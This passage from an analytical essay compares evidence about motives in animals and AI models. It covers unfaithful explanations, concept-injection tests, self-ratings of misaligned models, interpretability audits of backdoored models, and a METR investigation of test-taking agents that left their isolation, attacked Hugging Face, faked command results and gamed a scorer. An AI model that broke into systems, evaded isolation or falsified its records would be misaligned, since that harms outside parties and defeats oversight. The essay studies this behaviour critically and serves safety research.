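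Models also leave out influences when asked to explain an answer afterwards. The same study gave Qwen3.5-397B posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, along with the user's own verdict. In 150 cases where that verdict had changed the model's answer, the model never mentioned it as a reason. After training on explanations of its own behaviour, the model cited the verdict as a reason in 61 per cent of such cases, but also in 31 per cent of cases where the verdict had made no difference. The training therefore made the model report the influence more often without teaching it to tell reliably when the influence was there.

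Developers rely on readable chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. A more capable model may have less need to write down its steps, so the difficulty needn't be due to concealment.

### Concepts injected into a model

A model's self-report would be better evidence if the model could detect its own internal states. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested for this ability in 2025 by changing a model's internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. Lindsey recorded the activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted those that went with other text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model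 whether it noticed an injected thought.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. When the injected concept was capital letters, it reported a thought about loudness or shouting. It almost never reported detecting anything when Lindsey had injected nothing. It reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its answer, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

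Another of Lindsey's experiments resembled choice blindness. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. Its answer apparently depended on some trace of its earlier states, which the injection had falsified.

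Later studies found that this ability was narrow. Ely Hahami and colleagues reproduced the 20 per cent figure in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's performance collapsed when they changed the wording or offered several concepts to choose from. It was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models could often detect something unusual without being able to identify it. They then tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple.

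These experiments are good evidence that some reports depend on a model's internal states and not only on the text it has read. They are much weaker evidence that a model can report its reasons, because noticing a thought is different from knowing why one acted. For example, a person may notice a sudden thought of bread without knowing why she bought a loaf.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

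Models can also describe general features of themselves, sometimes after training that never mentioned those features. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used a known effect in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

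To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and scored the worst of ten replies to each. They also asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful options in imagined situations, and to rate themselves in four ways. For one of these self-ratings, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which description fitted the model. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

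| Models | Harmfulness of replies | Harmful options chosen | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models scored close to zero on all three measures. Across all 15 versions of the models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with harmfulness. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by asking it.

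However, training on wrong answers may make a model play a character who deliberately misleads people. Such a character gives bad advice and, if asked, describes itself as harmful. The model's self-rating could therefore be accurate even if the model had not observed its own behaviour, just as an actor playing Iago can call himself a villain without having reviewed his conduct.

The retrained trivia models are a rough test of these two explanations. Their replies were slightly more harmful than those of the models trained on insecure code, but they rated themselves as much less harmful. This might be because the training on correct answers changed the character's description of itself more than its behaviour. But the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies, so a model that is usually harmless might be right to give itself a low rating. Comparing the self-ratings with the average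 harmfulness of the ten replies would help to settle this.

None of these models had been trained to hide its harmfulness, so the correlation is weak evidence about a model that has something to gain by rating itself as safe.

### How researchers read activations

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's word by measuring its activations directly. The simplest method looks for a direction that goes with a concept. If a is the list of activations at one point and d is a list of the same length that stands for the direction, then:

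score = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

If each list had only two numbers, the direction (1, −1) would give the activations (3, 1) a score of 2 and the activations (1, 3) a score of −2. Researchers choose the direction using examples in which they know whether the concept is present. A high score on new text suggests that the model is representing the concept, or something that tended to appear with it in the examples.

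A *sparse autoencoder* finds many directions at once by learning to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the text that triggers it. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activations, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct them. All three tools involve interpretation, so a label that fits most examples may be wrong for a particular one, and a fluent description can contain guesses.

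### Testing whether the tools help

In August 2026 researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic tested whether these three tools help to explain behaviour. Their study, *Would this change your answer?*, introduced an automatic system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A second model reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them.
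3. An investigating model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

In one investigation, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The code contained a function with two inputs, "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE tried the following changes.

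| Change to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the inputs do | 73% |
| Inputs renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Inputs renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

The names of the inputs had misled Gemma, and the rest of the code hardly mattered. The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on CHIVE's written explanations, because the investigating model may have missed something.

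They then turned these edits into a prediction task. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the prompt, the reply and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. One predictor had only the transcript, while others could also use one of the three tools up to five times. None could run the edit, since that would have revealed the answer.

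The table shows how well three models predicted which of 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts mattered. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
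| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers tried more uses of the tools, different prompts and a second target model, Qwen3-8B, but found no gain.

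The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but the transcript given to the predictor already contained both. The predictor needed evidence of whether the feature caused the behaviour. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included such a causal link in only three of 479 cases.

Sometimes the output was misleading. When a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which nobody had mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder described the model as thinking of famous streamers. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

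The study also included a comparison with outsiders similar to Nisbett and Bellows's. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, then trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same kind of information. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Training had taught the models about typical behaviour, but the researchers found no sign that the models could also consult their own internal states. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction in the same two models, but on the narrower task of predicting the effects of planted hints. The CHIVE researchers suggest that their more varied task may need more training before an advantage appears.

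### What the result means for system cards

Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, often to investigate whether a model suspected it was being tested or knew it was doing something wrong. The post accompanying *Would this change your answer?* gives several reasons why the paper's negative result may not apply to those investigations. Most of CHIVE's cases were simple mistakes or odd choices, while system cards examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent what it is doing more distinctly in those cases. Investigators can also focus on cases where a tool gives an unusually specific result, whereas CHIVE averaged over many ordinary ones.

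System cards also often make claims about what a model believed without predicting what an edit would do. For example, a tool might indicate that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission check. That could be worth knowing in itself, but the researchers point out that it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought otherwise, which is a causal claim. They also note that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tools' findings with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript.

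They reasonably conclude that the tools can still be valuable, but that causal claims based on them are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. The test was easier because the causes were mostly visible in the prompt, and harder because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. Tools that add nothing there might still help with causes that leave no trace in the text, but that would need to be shown.

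### Finding behaviour that researchers implanted

Researchers can test the tools on models they have deliberately trained to hide something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

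An investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5 per cent of runs succeeded. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had another model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that used activations helped with some models, mainly those that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. In these models, the five activation tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average.

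Tools that use a model's activations made a large difference in a few cases. For example, one model was trained on documents to be sceptical of proposed AI regulations. Haiku discovered this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The sparse autoencoder found features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led Haiku to ask about AI policy. But two methods that didn't use activations each succeeded in 15 runs.

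Useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but Haiku's questions remained general ones about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often did well when their output was tested separately but did not help an investigator that had to choose its next question.

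These implanted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave distinctive traces in a model's activations. Still, investigations of the most resistant models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time on average. For these models, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

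Knowing what a model was trained to do also does not show why it does it. One of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench is steering conversations towards an emotional bond because the model "secretly" wants users to become attached. The researchers know they trained the model to behave this way, but AuditBench does not try to determine whether it acts from a desire for attachment or has only learned to write affectionate replies.

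### From detecting a representation to finding a cause

Neuroscientists, too, can find out what an animal represents without learning why it acts. Many cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from these cells as rats paused at a fork in a maze. Cells for places ahead of the rat fired in sequence, first along one path and then along the other. The rats seemed to be representing where each path led, but the recordings could not show whether this influenced which way they went.

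To find out whether such cells can affect behaviour, experimenters have to activate them. Nick Robinson and colleagues did this in 2020 in mice running through a virtual corridor. When they stimulated cells that normally fired where the mice got their reward, the mice were more likely to lick for it in the wrong place. The cells' activity influenced what the mice did, at least when experimenters produced it artificially.

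The same distinction applies when a model deletes a log file and a tool detects the concept of concealment. The model may have deleted the file to hide something, or it may have deleted it to save space and registered that this would also hide something. Or the file may have contained words about secrecy that would activate the concept in any model that read them. A representation that appears only after the deletion cannot have caused the deletion, and could be a judgement about what the model has just done.

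An experimenter can suppress the concept by subtracting its direction from the activations, then run the model again. If the model deletes the file less often, the representation probably contributed to the act. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues tried a related method on a model whose reason for an act they already knew, because they had trained it to add certain notes to its code only when it believed it was under evaluation. They could make it write code as it did in ordinary use by adjusting its activations along a direction related to evaluation, even when they told it in the prompt that it was being tested.

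Changing activations can also create behaviour that is weak evidence about the original model. One AuditBench tool adjusted activations to make models more honest. Many of the adjusted models confessed to faults they did not have, and Haiku's success fell to 22.3 per cent as it followed up the false confessions. A researcher who suppresses a concept should therefore also try random changes of the same size, to check that the effect doesn't come from disrupting the model in general. Even if the deletions stop only when the concept's own direction is suppressed, the model may have been using the idea of concealment to predict what a character in its situation would do, without wanting to hide anything.

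## Field observations and AI incidents

Some of the most discussed evidence about why animals and AI systems act as they do comes from behaviour that no experimenter set out to produce. A wild baboon, for example, isn't responding to an artificial task or to hints about what someone wants from it. But a field observer can't repeat the scene with one feature changed, as researchers do with language models, and has to rely on whatever records exist.

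### Tony and the gate

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, whose canon is that scientists should prefer explanations that appeal to lower mental processes, had a young fox terrier called Tony. To get out into the road, Tony put his head under the latch of the iron gate, lifted it and waited for the gate to swing open. Morgan remarks in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that an observer might well suppose the dog clearly saw how to get what he wanted.

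Morgan had watched the habit develop. At first Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate, sticking his head between the railings in one place after another and gazing at the road. He did this for three or four minutes and paid no special attention to the gate. Eventually he happened to put his head out beneath the latch and lift it. He pulled back and was already looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open, and he bolted. After that, Morgan always waited for Tony to lift the latch himself. It took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before the dog went straight to the right gap and lifted the latch without fumbling.

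This history is strong evidence that Tony did not work out the latch by looking at it. Köhler's criterion for insight is a smooth solution that fits the situation from the first movement. By the fourth week Tony's performance was smooth too, so the criterion works only if the observer knows that the animal hasn't practised.

Morgan went further and said that Tony never had any idea how or why looking out at that spot led to getting out. He was probably right about the mechanism, but a dog can learn an act by accident and later do it for a reason. Adams's rats knew nothing about levers at first, yet those with little training pressed them to get the food. Tony may likewise have lifted the latch to reach the road. To find out, Morgan would have had to let the gate swing open just as often when Tony left the latch alone, and see whether Tony stopped lifting it.

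Morgan's student Edward Shellard described a staghound that also opened a latched door. It scratched all over the door until a paw happened to hit the handle, and after about three years it was no better at this than when Shellard first noticed it. Someone who saw only the results would have thought both dogs had learned the same trick, but Tony had learned where to put his head, while the staghound had apparently learned only to scratch until the door opened.

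### Seventy-five reports of deception

Few observers can follow a wild animal as closely as Morgan followed his dog, especially if the behaviour is rare. Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne had seen baboons do things that looked like tricks, and thought that other primatologists probably had too but were reluctant to publish single anecdotes. They sent a questionnaire to 115 of them. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) includes all 75 records they received, even the dubious ones, and a few published cases. They defined *tactical deception* as an animal's use of an ordinary act in an unusual context, so that another animal that knows the act is likely to misread it, to the first animal's benefit.

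They sorted the records by what the act achieved, into five classes with 13 subclasses.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Concealment | A male chimpanzee courting a female covers his erection with his hands when an older male appears |
| Distraction | A baboon facing attack stands up and stares across the valley, and his pursuers stop to look |
| Creating an image | A chimpanzee hurt in a fight limps only where his rival can see him |
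| Using a third animal as a tool | A young baboon screams as if attacked, and an adult male drives a female away from her food |
| Deflecting trouble onto a third animal | A macaque attacks a bystander when a high-ranking male approaches, the male joins the chase, and the macaque goes on eating |

These classes describe effects, and an act can mislead another animal without that being its purpose. Whiten and Byrne therefore asked separately whether the details showed that the animal took account of what another could see. In one of their best cases, the primatologist Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend 20 minutes shifting about two metres to a place behind a rock, where she began to groom a young male. Her group's leader often did not tolerate such grooming. From a cliff above, Kummer judged that the leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the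 young male. A simple rule such as "move until I can't see the leader" would not have put her there. Kummer still wondered whether the arrangement was accidental, and his only reason for doubting it was that she had moved so slowly.

In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied that an animal could keep something out of another's line of sight without thinking about the other's mind. Povinelli and Vonk later raised the same difficulty about experiments with chimpanzees.

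Other critics objected to the anecdotes themselves. The psychologist Irwin Bernstein wrote that "the plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data'". He compared the questionnaire to asking people to report dreams about someone who then had an accident. Many people would reply, but nobody would know how many such dreams to expect by chance. Gordon Burghardt recalled Thorndike's old complaint that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody reports it, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, it becomes an anecdote.

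Whiten and Byrne had anticipated this objection and suggested that observers also record the innocent versions of an act. One of their cases was a female baboon who groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched his meat. They argued that if she grooms his chin in only one minute out of 1,000, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that she was doing it at such an opportune time by coincidence. That is right only for a minute chosen in advance. If observers watch a total of 5,000 minutes in which a male has meat, chance alone should produce about five such coincidences, and those are the minutes they will write down. The calculation should therefore also include the number of opportunities.

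Repeated observations make coincidence less likely. The primatologist who reported the macaque's trick had seen it more than 50 times in 27 years. Independent reports of the same tactic also make it less likely that one person imagined it. Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, later compared groups of primates using a larger catalogue and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees still showed disproportionately high levels of deception. The adjustment accounts for some species getting more attention, but not for the possibility, which Byrne and Whiten had raised themselves, that chimpanzees attract scientists who are keen to find cleverness.

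Seeing an animal do something more often doesn't show how the behaviour began. Watching fifty dogs lift latches, for example, would not have told Morgan how any of them had learned to do it. The sociologist John Baldwin pointed out that an animal might deceive another by accident, benefit, and do it again. The young baboon in the table may first have screamed because the female frightened him, and then learned that screaming near her brought food. Whiten and Byrne had asked for evidence about the origins of each act, and reported that even their most diligent correspondents "could contribute next to nothing on this question".

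### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators had much fuller records of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* here is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

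The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

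The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. Their first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had posted them. Whiten and Byrne could not have run such a check, because nobody had a complete record of the primates' behaviour to sample from.

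### The scorer or the answers

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A more obvious motive would have been to steal the answers to their test.

One reason is that the agents hardly needed the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that did not use the intended flaw. METR believes that OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

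Someone who knew the real scoring rule but saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they wanted Hugging Face's data for some purpose unrelated to the test. Their behaviour is easier to explain given how they interpreted the task. They acted on that interpretation as well as writing about it. Some avoided looking at the flag for their own task and warned newcomers not to look. Others had already seen theirs, thought this had ruined their chances, and volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs.

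METR also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 agents had expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. Most agents expressed both of the first two interests, so these counts barely show which mattered more. When asked to name each agent's main motive, the AI systems chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want a record of another's attempt so that it could copy the solution or see how the scorer had treated it. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

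The 97 agents also did not provide independent evidence, because they were copies of one or two models reading the same message board. If a few of them posted that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer, the rest could have taken up the idea and given it as their own reason. The primate reports are better evidence in this respect because they came from people watching different animals in different places.

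The agents were mistaken about the scorer, but they don't seem to have thought the attack was allowed. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was not intended, and that none decided it was part of the task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Their behaviour counts as misalignment, whatever the agents hoped to gain.

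### Gaps in the log

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked command results, because agents were testing ways to make cheating look legitimate. All the fakes METR found were small and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". METR can't rule out subtler fakes, and its search missed at least one case that METR already knew about.

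The fakes make the record of what the agents did less reliable, but they have less effect on the record of the agents' reasons. A search for agents planning to doctor their chains of thought found none. However, a chain of thought can omit an influence even if no one tampers with it, as happened when models left out hints that Anthropic's researchers had planted.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have. If the model accepted the agents' own accounts too easily, the tally of motives will reflect the motives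 they claimed.

The investigators could not test their explanation by experiment either. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the research model and locked it away. With access to the model, the investigators could have rerun the test and told the agents, truthfully, that no scorer would read their transcripts. If fear of the check drove the attack, the agents in the rerun should have submitted their flags without attacking Hugging Face.

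The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher mentioned that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents, and OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training in May. An agent with such a history might join whatever the others were doing, and mention the scorer because the board was full of talk about it. Its July transcript could look the same as one from an agent that joined to learn about the scorer. Morgan had no transcript of Tony's thoughts, but he saw the habit begin. METR had no comparable record of the agents' training.
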